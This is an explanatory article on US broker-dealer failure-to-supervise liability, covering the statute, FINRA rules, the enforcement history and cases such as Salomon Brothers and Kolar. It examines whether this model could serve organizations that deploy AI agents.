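# Broker-dealer failure-to-supervise liability as a model for organizations that deploy AI agents

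## What is failure-to-supervise liability?

Failure-to-supervise liability lets US regulators discipline a brokerage firm, or a manager inside one, for not taking reasonable steps to prevent and detect securities law violations by the people they supervise. The firm is responsible for how it set up its oversight and whether anyone carried it out, and an employee who steals or deceives is still responsible for the act itself.

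Between May 2015 and July 2022, financial advisors at Morgan Stanley Smith Barney, a large US brokerage, used customers' accounts to pay their own credit card bills. The federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), brought a case against the firm and found that four advisors had stolen millions of dollars and that the firm had missed hundreds of unauthorized transfers (SEC, 2024). Until at least December 2022, Morgan Stanley had no procedure for checking whether the beneficiary of an externally initiated payment had the same name as the advisor assigned to the account. The SEC attributed the failure to supervise to inadequate procedures and inadequate systems for carrying them out. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. It accepted a censure and a $15 million penalty, and agreed to have a consultant review every form of cash payment from customer accounts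 to third parties. It had already reached settlements to compensate the affected customers.

### The firms, the regulators and the comparison with AI

A broker trades securities for customers, and a dealer trades for its own account. A firm that does either or both is a broker-dealer. Its associated persons are its partners, officers, employees and others under its control. Those licensed to deal with customers or to trade are registered representatives, and those licensed to supervise are registered principals.

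The SEC, a government agency, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) both regulate these firms. FINRA is a private, self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces rules for its member firms under SEC oversight. Almost every broker-dealer has to join it. Older cases refer to its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The deployer is the organization that uses the agent, as distinct from the developer, who built the model or the agent. A deployer with several hundred agents is in roughly the same position as a brokerage with several hundred representatives. Both benefit from work they cannot watch action by action, and outsiders suffer some of the harm when that work goes wrong.

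### Section 15(b)(4)(E), element by element

The failure-to-supervise provision is part of Section 15 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which is codified in the U.S. Code under *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*. After notice and a hearing, the SEC can censure a broker-dealer, limit its activities, suspend it for up to twelve months or revoke its registration if the sanction is in the public interest and one of several listed grounds applies. Under subparagraph (E), one ground is that the firm has "failed reasonably to supervise" another person who commits a violation and is subject to its supervision. This ground has four elements.

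The SEC can bring a case under (E) only if a supervised person violated one of five federal statutes, the rules under them, or the rules of the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board. FINRA's rules are not included, so a representative's violation of a FINRA rule alone is not enough. Very poor supervision is also not enough if no supervised person committed one of these violations.

Another person must have committed that violation. The firm's fault is secondary, a failure to stop somebody else. (Whether software could ever count as the "person" is a problem for the rules on AI agents.)

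The offender must also have been subject to supervision by the firm or manager charged. This is rarely in doubt when a firm is charged over its own representatives. When an individual manager is charged, it depends on whether the manager was responsible for supervising the offender. Firms normally have a record of this because they must assign each representative to a registered supervisor, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-10* (2022).

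Last, the supervision must have been unreasonable. Congress did not define the word in (E), but it did specify when nobody can be found to have failed to supervise. That provision works as a defense with two parts, both of which must hold.

One part concerns design. There must be established procedures, and a system for applying them, that would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect such a violation "insofar as practicable". Because the test is what could reasonably be expected of the system, a single theft that it misses does not by itself prove the system bad. The other part concerns use. The supervisor must have reasonably discharged the duties that the procedures assigned, without reasonable cause to believe that people were ignoring the procedures. A good manual does not meet this requirement if nobody uses it. A manager who does every assigned check also falls short if there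 is good reason to think that colleagues are skipping theirs.

Morgan Stanley's supervisory system failed in its design because it had no name check. If the firm had generated a daily list of matching names but nobody had read it, the same thefts would have exposed a failure in how the firm used the system.

How much protection this gives in practice is debatable. In *A Failure to Supervise*, a client alert from the law firm Paul Hastings, Nowak, Zaccaro and Solomon (2019) complain that the SEC judges reasonableness with hindsight, often after it has already identified what it believes to be a violation. They are lawyers writing for the firms that face such charges, so their account may favor those firms, but the complaint has a basis in the structure of the statute. Because (E) requires an underlying violation, every case under it concerns a system that let at least one violation happen.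 The words "insofar as practicable" help only to the extent that the people deciding the case can set aside their knowledge of that violation.

Catalano makes a different criticism in *Someone Should Have Done Something!*, an article in *The Business Lawyer*, arguing that Section 15(b)(4)(E) contains no duty to supervise. The section authorizes sanctions but doesn't require anyone to do anything, whereas a neighboring provision on the misuse of inside information requires firms to establish, maintain and enforce written policies. On this reading, the content of the duty has to come from elsewhere, mostly from the rules of bodies like FINRA. If Catalano is right, anyone who wanted to copy the statute for another industry would also need a body to write the rules, or would have to leave courts and regulators to decide what supervision is "reasonable" case by case, after failures occur.

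### Individual supervisors

Section 15(b)(6) applies the same ground for sanctions to associated persons. If a branch manager fails reasonably to supervise, the SEC can censure the manager, limit their activities, suspend them for up to twelve months, or bar them from the industry.

As Catalano notes, an associated person ordinarily has no obligation to prevent a colleague's offense, and liability depends on the supervisory responsibilities the firm has assigned. FINRA takes a similar approach under its own supervision rule. Responsibility starts with the firm and its president, who delegate it to designated supervisors. A chief compliance officer's role is to advise, so the officer faces a supervision charge only if the firm also assigned that officer supervisory responsibilities. From 2018 to 2021, FINRA brought nearly 440 enforcement actions for supervisory failures and charged chief compliance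 officers in 28 of them. In 18 of those 28 cases, the officer was also the firm's chief executive or president.

### Rule 3110: a bad system is enough

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* directly requires each member firm to establish and maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. Final responsibility rests with the firm. The important difference from the statute is that FINRA does not have to establish any underlying violation to bring a Rule 3110 case, a position it supports with a 2016 disciplinary decision against the firm Lek Securities.

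If every advisor at Morgan Stanley had been honest, the SEC would have had no case under (E), but FINRA could in principle still have charged the firm over the missing name check. FINRA's rule therefore partly addresses the hindsight complaint, because an examiner can judge a system before anything has gone wrong. But it also creates a risk that firms will be charged over defects that would never have hurt anyone.

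### What customers can claim

Neither provision is mainly meant to compensate customers. The oldest tool for that is vicarious liability, or respondeat superior, the common-law doctrine that makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work. In Catalano's account, the employer pays whether it did everything in its power to prevent the wrong or nothing at all. The doctrine gives employers a reason to supervise but does not require them to.

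Congress created a related statutory liability in Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act, codified under the title *Liability of controlling persons and persons who aid and abet violations*. A person who controls a violator is liable together with the violator, and to the same extent, to anyone the violator is liable to, including the SEC in certain actions. A controlling person who acted in good faith and did not induce the violation is exempt.

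A 1990 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states addressed how these two fit together and where supervision comes in. Emil Wilkowski, a representative of the broker-dealer Titan Capital, had some clients make checks out to him personally, kept the money, and used Titan's stationery to forge receipts for investments that did not exist. Titan had learned early on that Wilkowski had concealed an old forgery conviction, but kept him on after he offered an explanation. Four clients sued. The trial court ruled for Titan, partly because Wilkowski was an independent contractor and partly because Titan had adopted rules on accepting payments and supervising contractors.

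Judge Norris (1990), in *Hollinger v. Titan Capital Corp*, held that a broker-dealer is a controlling person with respect to its registered representatives, regardless of their status under contract. The firm must prove its own good faith, and written procedures are not enough. It must show that it "maintained and enforced a reasonable and proper system of supervision and internal control". This standard closely resembles the two-part defense in Section 15(b)(4)(E), which covers both the design and the use of procedures, but it applies in a suit for damages. The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether Titan's supervision met the standard.

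The majority also held that Section 20(a) supplements respondeat superior rather than displacing it, so the clients could pursue Titan on both theories, and good supervision is no defense to the common-law claim. Judge Hall dissented on this point, arguing that Congress in 1933 had considered making controlling persons liable without fault, had chosen a standard of due care instead, and could not have meant courts to impose no-fault liability through the common law. The majority replied that Section 20(a) was meant to catch people who hide behind dummy companies and would otherwise escape common-law liability, and that the good-faith defense was for them.

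The majority joined several other appeals courts, and according to Catalano, the prevailing view is that the Section 20(a) defense protects individuals, not the company. The dissent has a point that little is left of the defense once a plaintiff can avoid it. Still, given the prevailing view, a brokerage should not count on good supervision to defeat a customer's suit over what its representative did on the job.

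| Route to the firm | Who can bring it | Is an underlying wrong needed? | Is good oversight a defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability (common law) | The injured customer | Yes, by an employee or agent acting within the scope of the work | No |
| Control-person liability, Section 20(a) | Anyone to whom the violator is liable, including the SEC | Yes, a violation of the Exchange Act or its rules | Yes, as proof of good faith; under *Hollinger* the firm bears the burden |
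| Failure to supervise, Section 15(b)(4)(E) | The SEC; customers cannot sue under it | Yes, a securities violation by someone subject to the firm's supervision | Yes, if both design and use were reasonable |
| Breach of Rule 3110 | FINRA | No | A reasonable system means there is no breach |

### Several liabilities at once

The failure-to-supervise provision applies alongside per-act liability, meaning liability for each harmful act however good the oversight was. A firm that supervises well can therefore still be liable for what its people do.

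Subparagraph (D), just above the failure-to-supervise clause in the Exchange Act, lets the SEC discipline a firm when any associated person has willfully violated securities law. Catalano says this provision operates like respondeat superior. The two-part defense is worded to apply to subparagraph (E), the failure-to-supervise clause, so on a plain reading good procedures do not block a charge under (D). Catalano nonetheless reads the scheme Congress enacted in 1964 as sparing firms whose programs were good enough. The text does not fit that reading well, though the history gives it some support.

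The same layers appear in ordinary cases. In September 2026 FINRA barred Rudy Anguiano, a former LPL Financial representative, for moving $1,731,000 from two customers' accounts to a company he owned, in ten transfers over about two years. Kelly (2026), in *FINRA bars former LPL broker for stealing $1.7 million from customers*, reports that LPL had fired him in late 2025 over an undisclosed outside business and has since reimbursed both customers in full. The bar addressed Anguiano's conduct and the reimbursement covered the losses, but a regulator could still pursue the separate question of whether LPL's supervision was reasonable, or choose not to.

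Borrowing from the broker-dealer model need not mean giving up liability for harmful acts by AI agents. The open questions are whether organizations that deploy agents should have a duty to design, run and review reasonable oversight of them, and whether that duty should add to liability for each act or, for some harms, replace it. The answers depend largely on whether "reasonable supervision", a standard developed around branch managers and salespeople, can have a definite meaning for software that acts thousands of times a day.

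## Why did Congress make good supervision a defense?

Before 1964, the SEC had poor tools for dealing with one dishonest salesman at a large, otherwise honest brokerage. If anybody under the firm's control committed a willful violation, the SEC could revoke the firm's registration, which effectively put it out of business. The SEC could also suspend the firm from the NASD or an exchange for up to a year. It had no direct power over the salesman unless he was a registered broker-dealer himself.

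The SEC did have an indirect way to punish individuals. The NASD needed the SEC's approval to keep a firm as a member if the firm employed someone who had been a cause of a revocation, suspension or expulsion. The SEC could therefore suspend a firm for a few weeks, name a salesman as a cause, and in effect drive him out of the industry. Catalano points out that these people had no procedural rights of their own, and that the SEC could not punish them without also punishing the firm.

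### How supervision became a duty

In 1944 the SEC decided a case against Bond & Goodwin, a firm whose salesman had misled investors into selling bonds he was buying for a corporate customer, then disguised the trades as the firm's own to hide the profits. The firm's main precaution had been to hire intelligent, experienced men and trust their judgment. It said that nobody else had known. The SEC answered that officers' ignorance does not excuse a firm when lax supervision kept them ignorant.

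Poor supervision had left the firm without an excuse, but the commissioners were still reluctant to close a business over one salesman out of many. Partly because the firm had added new controls, they gave it a lighter sanction, a thirty-day suspension from the NASD. They called supervision a matter of "business prudence", and nobody claimed that the securities laws required it.

A year later the offender was the St. Louis manager of E. H. Rollins & Sons, an underwriter with 29 offices. He had overcharged customers (mainly three charitable funds), traded excessively in their accounts, and made fictitious trades. The regional manager in Chicago, who took 25 percent of the profits on this business, had approved or set the prices of bonds sold to the funds. The firm argued that its branches were highly independent and that revocation would hurt many innocent people.

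The SEC replied that senior officers of a large organization cannot follow every detail, which makes good internal controls even more necessary. Those in authority had to show "the utmost vigilance whenever even a remote indication of possible irregularity" reached them. The SEC found grounds for revocation but offered to hold off if both managers left, and it suspended the firm for sixty days. This forced out a regional manager who had not appeared in the case.

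Reynolds & Co., a New York firm, had trouble in several branches between 1953 and 1959. In Carmel, California, a salesman traded heavily in accounts where he had discretion. The partner in charge relied on the office manager to watch the salesman, but the manager trusted him. A Chicago salesman made unauthorized trades for over a year while his superiors received a complaint, several cancellations and letters with forged signatures. In Berkeley, an assistant manager sold his own uranium shares while promoting them to customers. In Minneapolis, a salesman stole money by forging customers' signatures on checks.

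In its 1960 decision in this case, the SEC changed the status of supervision. It said it had "repeatedly held" that brokers have a duty to supervise their employees, citing *Bond & Goodwin* and *Rollins* along with industry rules. It then reasoned that anyone who neglects this duty participates in the resulting fraud. The SEC needed that second step because it could punish only violations of the securities statutes, which contained no duty to supervise.

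The sanction was again a thirty-day suspension, partly because the misconduct touched only about half of one percent of the firm's business. The SEC also named the partners and managers as causes. Everyone had settled, so no court tested the theory. Catalano calls the theory's legal basis tenuous, and that seems fair, although the SEC had some support from a 1952 appeals court decision. It upheld the expulsion of a firm whose controlling partner had failed to set up the supervision that NASD rules required. In the same year as *Reynolds*, the SEC's annual report (1960) listed broker-dealer supervision among the agency's current problems.

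Some of the Reynolds managers had seen clear warning signs. But in two 1963 decisions involving another New York firm, Sutro Bros., the SEC acted against managers even though there was no evidence that they were involved in the misconduct. Nearly two dozen Sutro salesmen had helped customers borrow more from an outside lender than federal credit rules allowed. The managing partner had banned the practice, and the salesmen hid it. The SEC held that notices, meetings and occasional discipline were not enough, and that the firm should have had "more specific and self-executing procedures".

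The other *Sutro* decision concerned unregistered shares sold through the Washington office. The office manager had looked into where the shares came from and seen documents that appeared to clear them, but a salesman was secretly working with the issuing company's controlling shareholder. The SEC accepted that the manager was not part of the scheme but found that he should have searched harder, given warning signs such as the size of the block. The firm received two concurrent fifteen-day suspensions, and the SEC named the managing partner and the office manager as causes.

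In less than twenty years, supervision had gone from a factor the SEC weighed when choosing a sanction to a separate ground of fault. Nobody had written down what counted as adequate supervision. Catalano's objection that the SEC was making up the standard case by case, in hindsight, is strongest for the Washington manager, who did make inquiries. It is weaker for the lending scheme, since a firm that bans a practice can reasonably ask itself how it would find out if the practice continued.

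### What the Special Study found

Congress ordered a broad study of the securities markets in 1961, and a separate group within the SEC carried it out. The *Special Study of Securities Markets* described an industry that had outgrown its controls. After the Second World War, the number of investors rose quickly, and brokerages opened branches far from their head offices. Many of the new salespeople were novices working out of sight of anyone experienced.

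In its letter sending the first chapters to Congress, the SEC (1963) admitted that neither it nor the industry had fully anticipated the problems that unqualified entrants would cause. It also said that too little attention had gone to supervisors such as branch managers.

According to Catalano's summary, the study identified central controls, defined objectives, and policies and procedures as the features of effective supervision. At a large firm, this meant audits and computer support at the head office, branch managers who reviewed each day's trades, and specific checks for common abuses such as excessive trading and unsuitable recommendations. Many firms did not meet this standard, and the study found excessive trading even at firms that had procedures to detect it. The NASD mostly charged firms with breaking mechanical rules, such as the requirement to initial transactions, and had no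 way of judging whether a firm's system worked.

The SEC (1963) study describes a supervisory system that looked sound but failed at the brokerage Shearson, Hammill. In 1960 and 1961, the firm's Los Angeles office promoted shares in USAMCO, a new vending-machine company, and customers bought more than $3 million worth in under a year. Salesmen spoke of earnings as high as $1 a share, but USAMCO never showed net earnings.

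Shearson's written policies put the customer's interest first, and its procedures called for branch managers to review all orders daily. But the branch manager and the regional partner had both bought USAMCO stock at $1 and sold shares at around $15 while their salesmen were recommending it. The head office had daily computer records of every trade in each security, and of every trade employees made for themselves. Closer attention to those records might have protected the customers. The study treated the case as a warning against "home-office abdication of responsibility".

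It therefore recommended that one senior executive at the head office be responsible for supervision, that branch managers with large staffs sell less and supervise more, and that firms program their computers to expose excessive trading. It also called for clearer standards from the NASD and the exchanges.

The SEC asked Congress for the power to discipline individuals directly and to impose sanctions milder than revocation. It complained that existing law revolved "around the firm as the regulated unit" even when an individual was the proper target.

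### What the 1964 amendments changed

Congress granted most of this a year later. The SEC could now censure a firm, or suspend it for up to twelve months, without going through the NASD. It could also bring a case directly against an individual, who gained a right to notice and a hearing. In its report, the Senate committee had called the old method "awkward" and possibly unfair, because a case against a whole firm could involve many innocent people. The committee noted that some individual violations went unpunished as a result.

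The amendments also made failure to supervise an express ground for discipline, for both firms and individuals, with the two-part defense for supervision that was well designed and properly carried out. The defense gave firms an incentive to supervise. A firm that is liable for every violation regardless of its efforts gains from supervision only by preventing violations. With a defense, supervision can also protect the firm after a violation it failed to prevent. Hugh Owens, an SEC commissioner, told a Chicago audience in 1965 that Congress had at the very least "encouraged" firms to set up comprehensive procedures.

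For individuals, the defense mainly limited a new risk, that a branch manager could be suspended or barred over somebody else's fraud. The Senate report said that a supervisor is not "an absolute guarantor" of subordinates' conduct.

The defense depended on having an individual below the firm to discipline. Once the SEC could remove the salesman directly, it could excuse a firm that had supervised him well without leaving the misconduct unpunished. An AI agent has no license to revoke, so a similar defense for its deployer might leave nobody facing a sanction.

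However, the Senate report stated that the new clause would not limit the SEC's existing power to discipline a firm for any violation by its associated persons. William Cary, then the SEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that in nearly all cases the agency would act against both the firm and the individual. Even a well-run firm therefore depended partly on the SEC choosing not to discipline it.

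The amendments did not define good supervision, and the NASD soon filled part of that gap by requiring written procedures and a designated supervisor in each supervisory office. Congress let the SEC write conduct rules for the minority of firms outside any self-regulatory body, and in 1967 the SEC required those firms to exercise "diligent supervision". Catalano infers that Congress wanted industry bodies to set the standards for everyone else. The inference is a good one, because Congress would have had little need to grant this power if the SEC could already set such standards for all firms.

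### Did the SEC abandon the design?

Catalano, who heads a law firm's broker-dealer practice and once worked in compliance at the brokerage PaineWebber, argues that the SEC dropped this scheme almost immediately because it had a backlog of cases about conduct from before the amendments. The SEC could not use its new power over individuals in those cases, so it still had to sanction a firm to reach the wrongdoer. It therefore kept using the theory from *Reynolds*, and by the time the backlog cleared, doing so had become a habit.

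The main evidence is a 1969 SEC decision against Paine, Webber, Jackson & Curtis. A salesman in the firm's Cleveland office had misled customers in 1962 and 1963 to get them to trade excessively. The hearing examiner recommended dropping the charges against the firm and its office manager. The examiner considered the firm's procedures reasonably acceptable and, although the manager had been negligent in enforcing them, saw no proof that more care would have stopped the fraud. The commissioners disagreed and censured both. They said Congress had merely codified the standards that the SEC had already set in its own decisions, and they quoted the demand in *Reynolds* for utmost vigilance at any remote sign of irregularity.

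The SEC's claim has real support. Cary had told Congress that the bill "expressly codifies the Commission view" that failure to supervise is a basis for proceeding against a firm, and the Senate report referred to a duty that the SEC had long recognized. Support for the vigilance standard is much harder to find. Catalano is right that a supervisor held to that standard comes close to being the guarantor that the Senate report had rejected, since almost any fraud looks, in retrospect, as though some remote indication came before it.

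The result in the Paine, Webber case may still have been correct. The manager knew that his deputy was not checking accounts regularly, which was enough to deny him the defense. The design of the firm's supervisory system was also questionable. Its daily list showed trades in chronological order, which made heavy trading in a single account hard to notice, and its spot checks reached only about two-thirds of accounts each year. The SEC could have censured both the manager and the firm under the words Congress enacted, without borrowing from *Reynolds*.

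Catalano also argues that the SEC moved the burden from firms to individual supervisors. By 1990 the head of its enforcement division was writing that individual supervisors, not firms, were the real base of the system. In later cases the SEC treated people as supervisors even though their firm's procedures had not given them that role.

Some of the shift began in Congress, though. The Senate report described the "primary purpose" of the supervision clause as reaching supervisory personnel more directly. The SEC also kept sanctioning firms. In 1992, it sanctioned Salomon Brothers and disciplined three of the firm's executives. The SEC seems to have added a loosely defined personal duty to the firm's duty rather than replacing it.

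The evidence on prevention is mixed. Catalano says that the SEC came to judge supervisors by how they reacted to signs of wrongdoing and gave less weight to routine checks. The Salomon case supports this claim, because the SEC charged that executives who knew of a trader's false bid did too little about it. The *Sutro* and Paine, Webber decisions count against it, because in both the SEC criticized missing or weak routine checks.

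According to a 2000 treatise that Catalano cites, the SEC had never dismissed a failure-to-supervise claim against a broker-dealer. This suggests that a firm had little hope of persuading the commissioners with this defense once they had brought the charge. But the SEC chooses its cases and settles many of them, so we can't tell from this how often good supervision kept a firm from being charged.

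Catalano proposes normally deferring to a firm if its management approved a rationally designed program and ran it in good faith, much as courts defer to the honest business decisions of company directors. This would give firms the certainty that the SEC's approach lacks, but it departs from the 1964 text in the opposite direction, because managers can sincerely approve procedures that fail the statute's test of reasonable design.

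## What counts as reasonable supervision of people?

A brokerage can learn what "reasonable" supervision means from FINRA's rules and from SEC and court decisions. The rules list the parts that every supervisory system must have, so a firm can check itself against them before anything goes wrong. How a supervisor should respond to signs of trouble is harder to determine. For that, the firm has to read the decisions, nearly all of which arose after someone failed to stop a violation.

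### The system FINRA requires

According to FINRA's *Supervision*, an overview for member firms, the scheme consists of three rules. Rule 3110 covers the supervisory system, Rule 3120 covers yearly testing of that system, and Rule 3130 requires an annual certification from the chief executive.

Rule 3110 requires a firm to put its supervisory procedures in writing. The firm must also designate a registered principal with authority over each type of business that requires broker-dealer registration, as FINRA explained in *Regulatory Notice 14-10*. It must assign each registered representative a named supervisor and make reasonable efforts to confirm that its supervisors have suitable experience or training. Representatives must attend a compliance meeting or interview at least once a year.

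A registered principal must review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. The firm also reviews letters, emails and internal messages, particularly for customer complaints, customer instructions, and anything involving customers' money or securities. Opening an email does not count as reviewing it. The record has to show who reviewed which message, when, and what they did about it.

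*In the Matter of Dean Witter Reynolds Inc* (2001), an administrative law judge's decision in a case the SEC's enforcement staff brought in the late 1990s, describes how Dean Witter supervised its office in Hayward, California. The brokerage had about 400 branches. The Hayward branch manager oversaw about 24 account executives and checked 50 to 70 order tickets a day for errors, large trades that needed approval, and patterns such as several customers buying the same security, supposedly on their own initiative. When Dennis Peterson took over the branch in September 1994, he also had to cover a satellite office, where he spent about 40 percent of his time until the firm hired someone to run it about six weeks later.

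The staff alleged that one account executive, Michael Oberholzer, had defrauded four clients, who were 63 to 78 when they opened their accounts. One client had lent him and his wife $90,000 under a note with no provision for interest. When she asked about trade confirmations she didn't understand, he told her not to worry about them. Dean Witter fired him in 1995 for breaking its policy on borrowing from clients. Peterson's predecessor settled, and the judge struck Dean Witter's affirmative defenses because the evidence did not support them.

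A daily check of order tickets can reveal odd trading, but a private loan from a client to a broker never appears on a ticket. Sending confirmations to customers does little to catch misconduct if the customer takes her questions to the same broker. A firm therefore needs several kinds of checks, and at least some should not depend on the person being supervised.

As one such check, a firm must inspect its supervisory offices at least once a year and its other branches at least every three years. The inspector generally cannot work at the location or report to anyone who does.

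Rule 3110 also bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to the people they supervise, or depending on those people for their pay or continued employment. Without this rule, a branch manager could have to supervise a top salesman who sets the manager's bonus. FINRA makes an exception where the firm's size or the supervisor's seniority makes compliance impossible, as with a one-person firm or a chief executive who also handles customers. The firm must document why it needs the exception and how its arrangement still provides reasonable supervision.

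### Sampling, software and responsibility

Firms must review all transactions, but FINRA lets them use a risk-based system in which a registered principal does not have to examine each trade in detail. The system has to give the firm enough information to focus on the areas with the most violations and the greatest risk. For example, a firm might look closely at every large trade in an elderly customer's account but only sample routine purchases of index funds.

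A firm must have procedures to catch correspondence about sensitive subjects, such as complaints and customer funds. It can decide how much of the rest to review based on risk. In 2007 guidance, FINRA accepted random sampling of email, software that searches for listed words and phrases, or a combination of the two. A word list misses a broker who avoids the words on it, and a random sample misses most of the rare problems, and more of them as volume grows.

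A registered principal can also delegate some of the review of correspondence to people without a license, but remains responsible for it and must take reasonable steps to see that they do it properly. Because FINRA leaves final responsibility with the firm, buying screening software doesn't transfer the duty to the vendor. Someone at the firm has to know what the software looks for and what it would miss.

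### Testing and certification

Rule 3120 requires a firm to test whether its procedures work. Designated registered principals run the tests and change the procedures where the tests show a need. At least once a year, they give senior management a report summarizing the results and any significant exceptions.

Under Rule 3130, the chief executive certifies that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, test and modify its compliance policies and supervisory procedures. The chief executive must also have met with the chief compliance officer in the previous twelve months. The chief executive certifies only that these processes exist, not that everyone at the firm has followed the rules.

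Penson Financial Services, a Dallas firm that settled trades for other brokers, shows how the two requirements can fall short. In December 2009, under an earlier version of the testing rule, its compliance staff tested whether Penson was meeting SEC deadlines for dealing with shares it had failed to deliver, and 112 of the 113 securities tested failed. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas R. Delaney II and Charles W. Yancey* (2015), an initial decision by an administrative law judge, compliance officers told the chief executive, Charles Yancey, about the results at a meeting in January 2010. The annual report attached to his certification that March omitted them.

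The test had also missed a more serious problem. The test covered the department that handled delivery failures caused by customers, but the stock loan department, which lent out customers' shares, was knowingly breaking the same rule. People in stock loan had told Thomas Delaney, the chief compliance officer, that the firms borrowing shares from Penson were resisting its efforts to comply. Delaney never told the colleague designing the test. A firm can run its annual test on schedule and still learn little if the tester does not know where the problems are.

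### Rulemaking in 2026

In 2026 FINRA has been revising a related rule, Rule 2210, on communications with the public. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision* (2026) reports that in July FINRA asked for comments on changing how firms supervise and review retail communications, which it has long required a registered principal to approve before use. In November it adopted an amendment that allows certain projections of performance from February 2027.

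Rule 3110 still requires a "reasonably designed" system. FINRA must file any change to the rule with the SEC, which generally has up to 240 days to decide on a proposal that needs its approval, according to FINRA (2026). Firms would therefore normally have months of warning before a substantial rewrite.

### Executives who knew: Salomon Brothers

FINRA's list describes a supervisory system in ordinary operation, but many SEC cases concern what supervisors did once they had reason to think something was wrong. In the best known of these cases, the supervisors knew that an employee had confessed.

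In 1991, no bidder at a US Treasury auction could bid for more than 35 percent of an issue at any one yield. On February 21, the Treasury auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes. Paul Mozer, who ran the government trading desk at Salomon Brothers, bid the full 35 percent for Salomon, then submitted two more bids of the same size in the names of customers who knew nothing about them. Salomon ended up with 56.7 percent of the notes. Mozer had a clerk write tickets that made it look as if the customers had bought notes and sold them back, and told the clerk not to send the customers confirmations.

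Salomon began to learn of the scheme by accident. An affiliate of one of the customers had bid in the same auction, and the Treasury wrote to the customer about the combined total, with a copy to Mozer. On April 24, Mozer showed the letter to his boss, John Meriwether. He admitted to one false bid and said he had never done it before or since. Meriwether told him his behavior was career-threatening and took the matter to Thomas Strauss, Salomon's president. Within a week, Strauss, Meriwether, the chairman John Gutfreund and the chief legal officer Donald Feuerstein had discussed it. Feuerstein told them the bid appeared to be criminal and the firm should report it.

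The four executives agreed to report Mozer's false bid, but the firm did not do so until August. For almost three months, nobody investigated Mozer or restricted his trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992) describes how each man relied on someone else to act. Meriwether thought he had done his part by telling his superiors. Strauss expected Meriwether and Feuerstein to handle it. Feuerstein expected the government to direct an investigation once it had the report, and Gutfreund assumed the others would do whatever was necessary. Meanwhile, Mozer submitted two more false bids, on April 25 and May 22.

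The SEC found that Gutfreund, Strauss and Meriwether had failed reasonably to supervise Mozer. They should have made sure that someone questioned the clerk and others on the desk and examined the records of the February auction. Those records would have revealed the second false bid and the fictitious trades. In the meantime, they should have limited Mozer's activities, for instance by keeping him away from customer bids or having someone verify those bids with the customers. When several supervisors are involved, they have to decide who will do what. The statutory defense did not help because Salomon had no adequate procedures for preventing and detecting such bids.

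All three settled without admitting or denying the findings. Gutfreund paid $100,000 and agreed never again to be chairman or chief executive of a regulated firm. Strauss paid $75,000 and accepted a six-month suspension, and Meriwether paid $50,000 and accepted a three-month suspension.

It would be hard to blame the executives for the April 25 bid, because Mozer submitted it a day after his confession, while his bosses were still arranging to meet. But they had four weeks before the May bid and did not restrict him, even though he had admitted to what their own lawyer called a crime. They were able to restrict him. In June, after press reports about Salomon's role in the May auction, Gutfreund and Strauss told Mozer not to bid aggressively in the next one.

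### Red flags

Supervisors more often see a red flag, a sign of possible wrongdoing that obliges them to look further, than get a confession. The SEC applied the red-flag doctrine in detail to George Kolar, who managed the Detroit area for Dean Witter and was responsible for four branches with about 120 representatives.

On August 14, 1992, Czerny, who sold insurance and estate-planning products to Dean Witter customers, called Kolar about Dean Turner, a salesman in the Troy branch. He said Turner was "selling away", which means selling investments outside the firm without its permission. The investments were notes from an equipment-leasing company. Czerny named three customers who had bought them and said he had a tax form showing that the leasing company's parent had paid Turner $57,000 in 1991.

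Kolar took this seriously and told his boss, who consulted a company lawyer. Four days later, Kolar and the Troy branch manager interviewed Turner, who said he was only an investor and showed them what he claimed was his tax return. The two managers saw no wages from the company on it, took the $57,000 for dividends or interest, and did not make a copy. Turner's accountant later produced the return he had actually prepared, which listed $34,282 in wages from the parent company and another $57,933.69 as business receipts, but Kolar and his colleagues had already dropped the matter. Turner went on selling the notes for nearly three years, and investors lost between $10 million and $14 million.

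*In the Matter of George J. Kolar* (SEC, 2002) held that a supervisor cannot rely on a subordinate's unverified word or, in circumstances like these, on documents the subordinate supplies. Kolar could have called the three customers, talked to Turner's sales assistant, or asked Czerny for the tax form, but he did none of these. The SEC suspended him from supervisory work for six months and fined him $20,000.

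Kolar argued that selling away broke the firm's rules and those of industry bodies but was not itself a securities violation. The SEC replied that suspicious circumstances are a red flag even if they are not themselves a violation, particularly if they have an obvious potential to lead to one. Kolar also objected to being held responsible "in perpetuity" for whatever Turner did next. The SEC left the general question open because Turner's later violations came from the same note sales that Czerny had reported.

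Kolar's strongest argument relied on the statutory defense. Dean Witter trained its brokers, reviewed their mail, sent customers confirmations and statements, and had brokers fill in yearly questionnaires about outside activities. Kolar said he had carried out his duties under these procedures. The SEC answered that if Czerny's allegation was true, all these measures had already failed to stop Turner, so a supervisor who had heard it could not keep relying on them.

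A firm's procedures can provide a defense for a supervisor who has no reason for suspicion. But a supervisor who receives a specific and credible warning has to investigate it, even if the firm's manual doesn't describe how.

### Who counts as a supervisor

People charged with failure to supervise often argue that they were not the offender's supervisor. Feuerstein, Salomon's chief legal officer, had never been Mozer's boss. In a report published with the settlement, the SEC explained why it regarded Feuerstein as a supervisor anyway.

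Legal and compliance staff do not become supervisors just because of their jobs. The SEC asks whether someone had enough responsibility or power, on the facts of the case, to influence how the employee behaved. Feuerstein met this test because management had brought him in to help respond to the false bid and because he had directed the firm's response to misconduct before. Someone in his position should direct or monitor an investigation, recommend limits on the employee, and check that management acts on the advice. If management doesn't act, the lawyer should consider going to the board, resigning, or telling regulators. The SEC did not charge Feuerstein, partly because it wanted to use the case to clarify its position.

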